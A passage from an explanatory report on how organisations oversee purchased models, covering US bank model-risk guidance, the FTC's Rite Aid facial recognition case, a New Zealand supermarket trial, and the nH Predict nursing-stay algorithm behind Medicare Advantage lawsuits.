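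Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it for drift. If the results move too far from what was expected, the bank may adjust the model's output, recalibrate the model or have it rebuilt. Under SR 26-2, each bank sets its own performance thresholds.

These checks depend on effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. Reviewers need all three. A skilled analyst whose bonus depends on launching the model is not independent. An outside consultant may be expert and independent, but if they cannot delay the launch, their review is only nominal oversight, even if the report is good.

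### Who uses, validates and audits the model

Banks usually divide the work among three groups, which many bankers call the three lines of defence. The business unit that uses the model explains the model's purpose, keeps to its approved use and reports strange results. Validators test the model and recommend changes or limits. Internal auditors check whether the validators did their job and whether the business unit followed the bank's policies, but generally do not test the model themselves.

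Banks give each group its own task in overseeing a model because the groups have different incentives. A lending department earns money by making loans, so its managers have a reason to like a model that approves more applicants. Many hospitals also involve several parties in evaluating a model, but those parties share a single task.

SR 26-2 lets each bank decide how to organise model validation. The agencies say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank arranges its departments. This flexibility helps a bank with only two or three people who understand statistics. It also makes it easier to place validators under the manager whose models they check, though the bank would then have to show that they can still object. A bank can hire outside validators, but it still has to oversee them and act on what they find.

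### When the vendor withholds code and data

A vendor may supply a complete model, or only data or settings for a model the bank runs itself. It may also refuse to share its code, training data or method because they are trade secrets. SR 26-2 acknowledges this but says the same principles apply. The bank should understand the model's design, data and performance, and should have its own staff or an outside party validate it. It should also document and justify any changes it makes to fit the model to its business.

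A bank can still do outcomes analysis without the code, as hospitals did when they tested the sepsis model. Judging conceptual soundness is harder. A vendor's description of its method may reveal an unsuitable assumption, but the bank cannot check that the description is accurate. The bank has its best chance of getting more information before it signs the contract, when it can still choose another vendor.

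Core service providers run the software that keeps a bank's accounts and processes its transactions. Replacing one is a large undertaking, so some banks have little choice but to stay with theirs. In September 2026 federal regulators proposed closer supervision of these companies. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the regulators' complaint that the providers sometimes disclose little to banks and can disrupt banks' efforts to check them. If banks cannot get answers from a major supplier, even with regulators urging them to ask, a hospital is unlikely to do better with the company that supplies its health records.

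The agencies also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on managing vendors and other third parties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks would remain liable for what vendors do when carrying out regulated banking activities for them. But the agencies accept that a young financial technology company may be unable to share some of the information a bank requests, and the bank could decide that other factors make up for what is missing. Examiners would give weight to the bank's "reasonable judgment". Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 16 December 2026.

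The FDIC is working with trade groups on an independent body that would help certify whether vendors meet the regulators' guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Certification could spare a vendor from answering the same questions for hundreds of banks, and a small bank would learn things it could not find out alone. The bank would still have to test a credit model on its own borrowers.

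### A purchased credit model, from request to withdrawal

In a hypothetical example, a bank with $50 billion in assets wants to replace its personal-loan scorecard with a vendor's machine-learning model that estimates each applicant's probability of defaulting within 12 months. The vendor shares a description of its method, a summary of its development data and its own test results, but not the code or the underlying data.

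The head of consumer lending requests the model and states that it will score applicants for loans of up to $20,000. The bank adds it to the inventory as unapproved. Risk staff rate its materiality as high because it will help decide who gets credit across a $2 billion portfolio. With that rating, the bank cannot use the model until the validators have finished.

The validators report to the chief risk officer, not to the head of lending. They notice that the vendor's development data included few self-employed borrowers, who make up a fifth of this bank's customers. To see whether that matters, they run the model on 20,000 old loans, using only what the bank knew when each borrower applied, and compare its predictions with the defaults that followed.

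| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 16,000 | 400 | 440 | 1.10 |
| Self-employed | 4,000 | 220 | 360 | 1.64 |
| All | 20,000 | 620 | 800 | 1.29 |

The model slightly underestimates defaults among salaried borrowers and badly underestimates them among the self-employed. The head of lending wants to launch it for everyone, because the purchase is less worthwhile if it leaves out the self-employed, who are a fifth of customers. But the bank's policy lets the head of validation restrict a model's use, and she approves it for salaried applicants only. Loan officers still use the old scorecard for self-employed applicants. This is effective challenge, because the validators' objection changed what the bank did.

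Under the terms of the approval, the bank must recalibrate the model if actual defaults over a year exceed 1.2 times the number predicted. If they exceed 1.5 times, or if the model no longer ranks borrowers better than the old scorecard, the bank must withdraw it and go back to the scorecard. The head of lending is responsible for withdrawing the model, and the head of validation can order the withdrawal if he does not.

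In the first year, the bank makes 10,000 loans with the model. The model predicts 250 defaults and 310 occur, a ratio of 1.24, so the bank has to recalibrate. It cannot retrain the model, but it can multiply every estimate by 1.24, which turns a 4% risk into about 5%. Bankers call this adjustment an overlay. It corrects the overall level of risk but not the ranking of applicants, so it cannot repair a model that has stopped distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones. The separate limit on ranking covers that failure.

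The bank also has to choose how long a period the comparison should cover. If the model were exactly right and each default were independent of the others, the number of defaults in 10,000 loans would have a standard deviation of about 16, so an excess of 60 is very unlikely to be chance. For a single quarter's 2,500 loans, the model would predict about 63 defaults with a standard deviation of 8, and the results would exceed the 1.2 limit by chance in about one quarter in 20. A small lender may need to wait longer for a reliable answer or accept more false alarms. These calculations are less reliable in a recession, when defaults tend to cluster and are no longer independent.

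Outcomes take 12 months to arrive, so the bank also watches early missed payments and changes in who applies. Its contract requires the vendor to announce new versions, and the validators test each one before the bank adopts it. Internal auditors later compare a sample of loan files with the terms of the model's approval. This would reveal whether loan officers had started using the score for self-employed applicants, which the figures for salaried borrowers would not show.

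These checks would not easily reveal that the model is rejecting reliable borrowers. The bank sees repayments only from people it lent to, so the ratio of actual to predicted defaults could look excellent even if the model turned away many good customers. The bank would lose profit, and the rejected applicants would lose access to credit. American fair-lending law also forbids discrimination in credit decisions, so the bank needs to compare approval rates between groups and investigate large differences.

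### What examiners can enforce

A bank can depart from SR 26-2 without breaking any rule. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the legal term for conduct that endangers a bank.

On 27 August 2026 the OCC and FDIC finalised a rule that sets a higher bar for what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). It also raises the bar for issuing "matters requiring attention", the formal notices that tell a bank to fix a problem. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies of this kind, warning that they could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner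 Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The American Banker article argues that examiners will ask about a bank's testing and effective challenge anyway. Some evidence supports this. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June 2026. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. A bank has good reason to prepare its answers, but if it decides that independent validation costs too much, the examiner now has less power to object.

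SR 26-2 is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks can generally rely on their own risk practices unless they use many complex models or do business beyond ordinary community banking. This spares them a lot of paperwork, but they are also less likely to have their own data scientists or much influence over a vendor. State regulators may fill part of the gap. According to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, they supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI.

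### Generative AI and agents

The agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of SR 26-2 because they considered them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a bank's machine-learning credit score, but not a chatbot that explains the loan or an agent that gathers the applicant's documents and moves the application along. The agencies tell banks to use their general risk management for such tools.

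The American Banker article accepts that SR 11-7 suited large language models badly and that applying it rigidly slowed careful projects, but it objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. AI agents are also hard to fit into a routine that gives each model an owner, a validator and a performance limit. When several agents work on one process, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and an early mistake can spread before anyone sees it. A bank could miss this even if it validated every agent separately. The bank would bear most of the financial risk, because vendor contracts often cap liability at 12 months of fees and insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from standard liability policies since January 2026.

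In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The request was still only planned on 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) went further on its own, giving its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "super intelligence", a recent executive order's term for artificial intelligence. The framework applies mostly to generative AI and agents. Examiners are to give more weight to what would happen if a system failed, and to how much it can do without a person, than to how advanced it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

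Like SR 26-2, the OCC's framework includes an inventory, named owners and independent testing. It also covers human oversight directly. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a person monitoring a system should have the authority and "practical ability to intervene". An employee alerted after an agent has sent the money would not have that ability. Banks may also adapt their testing for models that vendors update continuously. But the framework is advice to examiners, sets no requirements for banks, and covers only banks that the OCC supervises.

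### Britain and Singapore

Since May 2024 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has expected banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. Its principles cover AI models, with no exception for generative ones. The regulator also expects banks to check that a vendor's model meets their own validation standards, and to monitor it using their own outcomes.

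The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly include generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess the risk of each use, much as American banks do for conventional models, and could match their controls to that risk. The American agencies, by contrast, excluded the newest systems because they were changing quickly.

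Even with rules like these, a firm may not understand what it has bought. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, a third of financial firms' AI uses came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. Only 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly, which the regulators attributed largely to third-party models. The figures are two years old and self-reported, and firms may well have overrated their own understanding.

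## Rite Aid: facial recognition bought and used without checks

American stores have no equivalent of the bank examiners who ask how a firm tests the models it buys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can sue a store for unfair practices, but usually only after customers have been harmed. In December 2023 it sued Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain with more than 2,000 stores, over facial recognition software the chain had bought to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC (2023) alleged that employees had followed, searched and ejected innocent customers because the software mistook them for other people.

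Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them. Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023) reports that the company fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and said they concerned a pilot that ran in a limited number of stores and had ended more than three years earlier. Many of the FTC's figures, however, come from records made by Rite Aid's own systems and staff.

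### From a photograph to a confrontation

Rite Aid used facial recognition software from two vendors in succession. It built a watchlist of people it suspected of committing crimes in its stores and some people the police had asked businesses to look out for. Each entry, called an enrolment, held a photograph and whatever else the company knew about the person.

Cameras captured the face of everyone who came in, and the software compared it with the watchlist. It gave each comparison a confidence score, which was higher when the two pictures seemed more likely to show the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. Most watchlist entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

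Employees were supposed to act on a match only if they believed it was right. This was nominally human-in-the-loop oversight, but employees had little to base a judgment on. Alerts generally left out the confidence score, so they could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed the threshold. Rite Aid also told staff to call out the enrolled person's name before asking anyone to leave, but by July 2020 most enrolments had no name.

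Company policy called for one to two hours of training, but Rite Aid almost never checked that employees had received it. The training materials explained how to use the app and add photographs. They hardly mentioned false matches, and Rite Aid never taught anyone how to compare two faces.

Employees often went further than an alert's instructions. When told to observe a person or offer customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing. Automation bias may explain some of this, but Rite Aid also did little to encourage restraint when it trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

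### What the vendors promised about accuracy

Rite Aid asked neither vendor for test results. In its contract, the first vendor gave no warranty that its facial recognition was accurate or reliable, and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. It also stated in some alerts that the user bore the entire risk if the information was wrong. The second vendor described each match as "PROBABLE" in its alerts and advised discretion.

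These terms do not prove that the software was poor, because a vendor may limit its liability for a good product too. But Rite Aid could tell from them that neither vendor would vouch for the alerts. A bank in that position would be expected to ask for performance data and run its own tests. Rite Aid tried the first system in a few stores but did not measure how often it was wrong. An internal presentation then argued for expansion and listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". By the time the company changed vendors, it had seen, or should have seen, many false alarms, but it still did not ask about accuracy.

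### Poor photographs and a long watchlist

The first vendor had warned that an enrolment without a good photograph was "not useful", so Rite Aid wrote standards that required even lighting, a neutral expression and no glasses. Employees regularly ignored them. They enrolled blurred stills from security cameras, and sometimes photographs of driving licences or video screens. One employee told a vendor that most of the images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst. An executive complained that one enrolment, which carried an instruction to contact the police, had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day someone uploaded it.

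Rite Aid's long watchlist made false matches more likely, because each person added was another whom an innocent shopper might resemble. If the software wrongly matched a shopper to any given person on the list once in 10 million comparisons, it would wrongly flag about one shopper in 50,000 with 200 people on the list, and about one in 500 with 20,000. Rite Aid enrolled at least tens of thousands of people and generally kept their images indefinitely. Its stores received alerts about people enrolled on the other side of the country.

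### Who was more likely to be flagged

About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where White people were the largest racial or ethnic group. But about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. Black, Asian and Latino customers were therefore more likely to have their faces scanned, and would have been wrongly flagged more often even if the software had been equally accurate for everyone.

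Rite Aid's facial recognition was probably not equally accurate across race and sex. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores than alerts in mostly White areas. Alerts for enrolments with typically feminine names were also more likely to have low scores. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong, so the FTC inferred that these customers faced more false matches. This evidence is indirect because Rite Aid never tested error rates by race and sex.

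In one incident, the software matched a Black woman to a photograph that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake.

### Why Rite Aid could not see the harm

Rite Aid knew that its software made mistakes but did not know how many or whom they harmed. The first system had no way to record whether an alert was right. The second let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match" or note what they had done about it, and company policy required them to do so for every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded nothing for about two-thirds of alerts.

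Gaps that large make an error rate almost meaningless. Suppose a system issues 900 alerts and employees record the outcome of 300, marking 100 as bad matches. The share of wrong alerts could be anywhere from 11%, if the other 600 were all correct, to 78%, if they were all wrong. Rite Aid employees did record thousands of bad matches, so they were exercising some judgment, but the company did not use their reports to correct the watchlist.

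Even without those reports, the alerts contained many signs of false matches. In the same eight months, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. More than 2,000 would have required someone to travel between distant places impossibly or implausibly fast. A photograph that a Bronx store uploaded in May 2020 had produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts and marked all of those as bad matches, but Rite Aid kept the photograph active. A weekly list of the enrolments with the most alerts would have exposed the problem photograph.

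Complaints could have revealed some of the harm that the records missed, but Rite Aid did not tell customers that it used facial recognition and told employees not to reveal it. A person wrongly accused of theft had no reason to suspect the software and no effective way to get the underlying error corrected. Several customers blamed racial profiling. After employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl over a false match, her mother told the company that she had missed work because her daughter was so distraught.

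To learn from such complaints, Rite Aid would have had to trace each one to an alert and count them together. Even then, it would have missed people who never complained, including those who didn't notice employees following them around a store. False-match records can cover those cases, but only if employees admit their mistakes. A firm needs both complaints and false-match records so that it can compare them. A store with many complaints but no recorded false matches is probably failing to record them.

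### The order as a specification for oversight

A federal judge signed the settlement in February 2024. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them. It would have to set up a written monitoring programme under a named, qualified employee before using any other biometric surveillance on customers, or before resuming facial recognition after the ban. Other deployers could adopt much of that programme.

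Rite Aid would have to test a system before use and at least once a year after that, in conditions close to those in its stores. Testers would run the system on volunteers, measure how often it was wrong and check its matches against independent evidence, such as identity documents. They would also look for differences by race, sex, age and disability. Rite Aid's contracts would have to require vendors to supply any information it needed to assess the risks.

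The company would record whether each alert was wrong and how employees responded. At least once a month, it would review the watchlist and remove any photograph that had caused two or more wrong alerts or fell below its quality standards. Under that rule, the company should have removed the Bronx photograph after about a month. Employees would receive yearly training on judging matches, the system's known weaknesses and automation bias. Anyone who broke the rules would lose access to the system.

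Rite Aid would have to post signs telling customers about the system. It would also have to tell people when it put them on a watchlist, explain why, and offer them a copy of the photograph. If an alert led employees to do something that could harm a customer, the company would have to explain the alert's role to the customer and say how to complain. It could withhold these individual notices for safety reasons.

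The company would acknowledge each complaint within seven days. Within another 30 days, it would state in writing whether the match had been wrong and how it had reached that conclusion. It would remove a photograph from the watchlist after two wrong matches, including any discovered through complaints.

Under the order, Rite Aid could not use a system without reliable scientific evidence that its output was likely to be accurate. It would also have to stop using a system if it had reason to believe that errors risked causing substantial harm, such as discrimination or severe emotional distress, and it could not promptly fix the problem. Rite Aid's lack of measurements had made it easier to keep using its system, but under the first rule it would be a reason to switch the system off. The order sets no maximum error rate, so the company would still have to decide what level of accuracy was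 enough, and report its assessment to its board every year.

Rite Aid paid no fine. An FTC spokesperson told Retail Dive that a 2021 Supreme Court decision had removed one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. The company had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023 and was already closing more than 150 stores. It filed again in 2025 and closed its last stores that year, well before the ban was due to end, so it is impossible to know whether the programme would have made facial recognition safe in its stores.

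### Foodstuffs North Island: two people check each match

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket co-operative, tried facial recognition in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The country's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, had recommended a trial and ran an inquiry alongside it. The stores bought their software from Vix Vizion, an Australian company, and still use it.

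Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out the co-operative's current rules. A store may enrol only adults it reasonably believes have done something on a defined list, such as assaulting or threatening people, stealing high-value goods, or helping someone else do so. Two trained employees check each enrolment and the quality of its photograph. Each watchlist applies to one store, which keeps it short. Offenders stay on it for up to two years and accomplices for three months. Within a minute, the system deletes the faces of people who match nobody on the watchlist.

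When the system finds a match, two trained employees must agree that it is right before anyone acts. The second employee's check is most useful if they study the pictures before hearing the first employee's opinion, but the published rules do not require this.

During the trial, the cameras scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat scans of the same people, and the system issued 1,742 alerts, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). That is about one alert for every 130,000 scans. Employees confirmed 1,208 of the alerts, or 69%, and left the other 534 unconfirmed, so the human check evidently had some effect.

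### How many people the stores misidentified

The number of mistakes reported in the trial grew with each closer examination. Foodstuffs North Island gave the first count when the trial ended. Scarlatti, the analytics firm it paid to evaluate the trial, gave a higher one, which the co-operative published in *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, explains that the count in the Commissioner's full report was higher still.

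| Date | Who counted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Foodstuffs North Island | One misidentification, plus four customers whose identity employees established by talking to them |
| December 2024 | Scarlatti | Nine people wrongly approached, two of whom employees asked to leave |
| June 2025 | Privacy Commissioner | Up to 13 failures of the checking process, plus 104 cases with unclear records |

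Sagen adds the last two figures to get 117 potential failures. Some of the 104 unclear cases may have been correct matches with poor notes, so 117 is an upper limit. The failure rate is therefore between about 0.7% and 6.7% of the 1,736 alerts in her count. That range is wide, but Rite Aid's records would not have supported an estimate nearly as precise.

Scarlatti attributed all nine of its cases to human failures. This somewhat understates the software's role, because employees had a match to misjudge only because the system had flagged the wrong person. The Commissioner also found that low-quality watchlist images had contributed to one serious misidentification, and that Foodstuffs should have checked for such images before the trial.

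After a store wrongly removed her, shopper Te Ani Solomon told RNZ (2024) that she had never in all her life "felt so powerless". She had to explain in front of her son that she was not a thief. She took her case to a tribunal (RNZ, *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified*, 2025).

### Whether the trial reduced harm

Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition cut serious harmful behaviour, such as assaults and abuse, by 16% in the trial stores. That amounted to about 100 incidents, according to RNZ's *Facial recognition technology reduces serious harm in supermarkets by 16%* (2024). About half the reduction came from employees approaching people and half from deterrence. Scarlatti later estimated a 13% reduction, with 369 serious incidents avoided, from the start of the trial to early July 2026.

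The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The evaluators had planned to compare stores that used the technology with stores that did not, but the comparison stores gradually stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluation relied more on changes over time, which other events could have caused. Foodstuffs initially claimed 130 avoided incidents, but Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* notes that the company's 320 stores together had reported only 130 incidents of assault or abuse in an earlier six-month period.

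If Scarlatti's figures are right, the stores wrongly approached about one person for every 11 serious incidents they prevented. Solomon considered that a high rate of harm. Scarlatti judged that the benefits outweighed the harm, but the customers and employees who avoided an assault were mostly not the people the stores wrongly accused.

The Commissioner found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act because its safeguards reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one. Warner's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that his office stressed this was "not a green light" for other retailers. Foodstuffs South Island, a related co-operative, has nevertheless cited the trial's results to support its own trial in three Christchurch stores, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*.

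### What the stores still cannot check

The Commissioner warned that the software came from overseas and had not been trained on New Zealand's population, so he could not rule out bias against Māori and Pacific people. He wants stores to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. The trial could not settle whether the software was biased because, as Sagen notes, the stores had not recorded the ethnicity or sex of the people they misidentified. Foodstuffs cites a US government laboratory's finding that the software is highly accurate on unposed photographs, but this does not replace local validation.

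Foodstuffs has since raised the match threshold from 90% to 93%, slightly above the 92.5% the Commissioner recommended. Stores review their watchlists every three months (the Rite Aid order requires monthly reviews) and delete enrolments that cause too many false alerts. People can email to ask for removal. Stores have a separate process for misidentifications, because removal doesn't help a shopper who only looks like someone on the list.

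Stores may also use contracted security guards to respond to confirmed matches. In a 2025 case about guards at two of the co-operative's supermarkets, Webster warned that "outsourcing functions does not outsource accountability" (1News, *Two Pak'nSave stores ruled to have breached privacy of customers*, 2025). The case did not involve facial recognition.

At midnight, the system deletes the new photograph that triggered each alert. Head office keeps a written record of the alert for three years, without the picture. Deleting the photographs protects shoppers' privacy, but an auditor checking whether two employees confirmed the wrong person can compare the faces only if the store still has its separate security footage.

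## Medicare insurers and nH Predict: staff held to an algorithm's estimate

At Foodstuffs North Island, two employees have to agree on a match before anyone acts on it. A check like that is worth little if managers judge the employees by how closely they follow the software. STAT, an American health news site, found this problem at naviHealth, a company that reviews nursing-home stays for health insurers. According to STAT, naviHealth pressed its staff to keep each stay close to the length predicted by an algorithm called nH Predict. The insurers deny that the algorithm decides anyone's coverage, and no court has yet ruled on whether it does.

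Medicare is the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. By 2023, more than half of those eligible had chosen a private version called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers. After a fall or a stroke, a member may need weeks of care in a skilled nursing facility. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, states that the average stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, while 30 days of home visits cost about $1,907. An insurer therefore saves money when a patient goes home sooner.

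### From a patient's record to a discharge date

nH Predict uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a database of 6 million. From their histories it estimates the patient's mobility, cognitive capacity and medical needs, how long the stay will last and when it will end, as described in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

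The Senate subcommittee obtained one of these estimates, which predicted a 16.6-day stay for a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. The timing is suspicious, but the patient might also have recovered as predicted. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, described a case with the same figure and more direct evidence. A naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day prediction when arguing that a patient named Walter had recovered enough to lose her coverage. The denial came two days later. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, another naviHealth customer.

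The length of a past stay is a poor measure of how much care a patient needed. According to Futurism, Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable", because people also leave nursing homes when their money or insurance runs out. A model trained on past stays treats those departures as if the patients had recovered. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had a similar flaw because it partly learned to predict what doctors were about to do.

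naviHealth supplies reviewers as well as software. Humana, one of the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, has had a contract with it since August 2017. UnitedHealth's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, began using its services in July 2019, and UnitedHealth's Optum unit bought the company in May 2020. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Humana was thus an outside customer that bought both the prediction and at least some of the human review from one supplier, which then became part of a competitor's group. The hospitals and banks in the earlier cases mostly employed their own reviewers.

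### The right to decide and control over the decision

By the insurers' account, each member of staff has a clear role. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that a care coordinator, often a nurse or physical therapist, works with the patient and the nursing facility and may approve care but not deny it. If the coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director, a licensed physician who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. naviHealth gives new medical directors eight to twelve weeks of training. Its spokesperson Aaron Albright told KFF Health News that nH Predict helps with discharge planning and that its predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only".

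In their 1997 paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained why such a division of roles may not hold in practice. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is actual control over the decision. In their model, a manager with formal authority who learns enough to judge the options chooses the one they prefer. An uninformed manager accepts a better-informed subordinate's proposal if their interests are similar enough, because overruling it would be a guess. The subordinate then has real authority over that decision. Overloaded or rushed managers give up more real authority.

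Suppose a medical director has time to study one file in five and accepts the coordinator's view on the other four. The director has formal authority over all five decisions but real authority over only one. In February 2026 naviHealth had about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators per director. If each coordinator referred one case a day, a director working eight hours would have half an hour per case. If each referred three, the director would have ten minutes per case.

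nH Predict produces an estimate that a coordinator could ignore, so the software does not hold the real authority. If managers punish staff for departing from the estimate, those managers control the outcome, even though their names appear on none of the denials.

### What a 1% target leaves to the staff

According to Futurism's summary of STAT's investigation, managers told staff in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 narrowed this to less than 1%. *Denied by AI*, STAT's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, reports that staff who did not comply risked losing their jobs. UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide.

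With a predicted stay of 20 days, a 1% tolerance leaves 0.2 days of discretion, or just under five hours. The earlier 3% tolerance leaves 0.6 days. If the insurer covers care by the whole day, neither tolerance allows an extra day. A 1% tolerance equals a full day only when the predicted stay is 100 days, the longest that Medicare covers.

This calculation assumes that the target applied to each patient separately, which the public evidence does not establish. STAT's prize entry calls it an "overall target", which suggests an average across many patients, and Futurism's description of the instructions could mean either.

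Applying the 1% tolerance to the average stay would give staff more room, but extra days for one patient would leave fewer for the others. A coordinator with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, would have 1,000 predicted days in total and could allow ten extra days across the group. The coordinator could give all ten to one patient who was recovering slowly, but the other 49 would then have to leave as predicted. Any further day for one patient would mean shortening another's stay.

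The number of patients in the average matters too. Suppose the predictions are correct on average, but patients' real needs vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. For 50 patients, the average need would then have a standard deviation of 8/√50, or about 1.1 days. A coordinator who considered only clinical need would average within 0.2 days of the prediction about 14% of the time. Reaching 95% would take roughly 6,100 patients. A large company could therefore meet a 1% target across its whole business without pressuring anyone, but a single coordinator could meet it only by luck or by fitting discharges to the prediction.

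Such a target also undermines the most obvious test of the software, which is to compare its predictions with what later happens, as a bank does with its models. Staff can make a prediction come true by ending coverage on the predicted day, and nH Predict would then look almost perfectly accurate even if many patients went home too early. If naviHealth added those stays to its database, future predictions would repeat the error. A fairer test would use an outcome the target does not determine, such as how many patients return to hospital within a month.

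### The lawsuit against Humana

In December 2023, members of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans sued the company in a federal court in Kentucky (*Barrows v. Humana*). In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed in April 2024, they accuse Humana of using AI "in place of real doctors". They say that reviewers who depart from nH Predict's estimate face discipline or dismissal, and that Humana refuses to show patients the nH Predict reports. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, says that Humana refused to cover the same care seven times in a month, although she had won an appeal before each refusal. She says five more refusals followed a later hospital stay.

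In August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky allowed four of the claims against Humana to continue: breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud. A judge must assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so the *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) does not find that Humana did what the plaintiffs allege.

People normally must complete Medicare's own appeals process before suing. The members had not, but the court excused them because, on their account, the process was futile. They allege that Humana answered successful appeals with new denials. They say it also paid most of the claims that reached an administrative judge, which ended those cases before anyone could examine its use of nH Predict. The court also accepted, for now, that patients who went without care had suffered medical setbacks that a later payment could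 not repair.

The surviving claims rest mainly on the members' allegation that Humana's plan documents promised an individual assessment by medical professionals and that their premiums paid for one. The members may therefore be able to win without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong, but they would have to show how Humana reached its decisions.

Humana calls the accusations "categorically false". In the *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025), Humana says that physicians made every denial individually and applied only Medicare's coverage criteria, and that nobody used nH Predict for at least one plaintiff. Confirming that physicians made every denial would settle who held formal authority, but the court would still need to know how much the physicians relied on coordinators and whether those coordinators had targets to meet.

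In its July *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky gave the members until 15 October to ask for permission to represent all affected customers. Humana has until 13 January 2027 to respond. The court has not set a trial date.

### The parallel case against UnitedHealth

The family of Gene Lokken and other UnitedHealth customers brought a similar case in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken had gone into hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover the care he received after its denial, but denies any liability.

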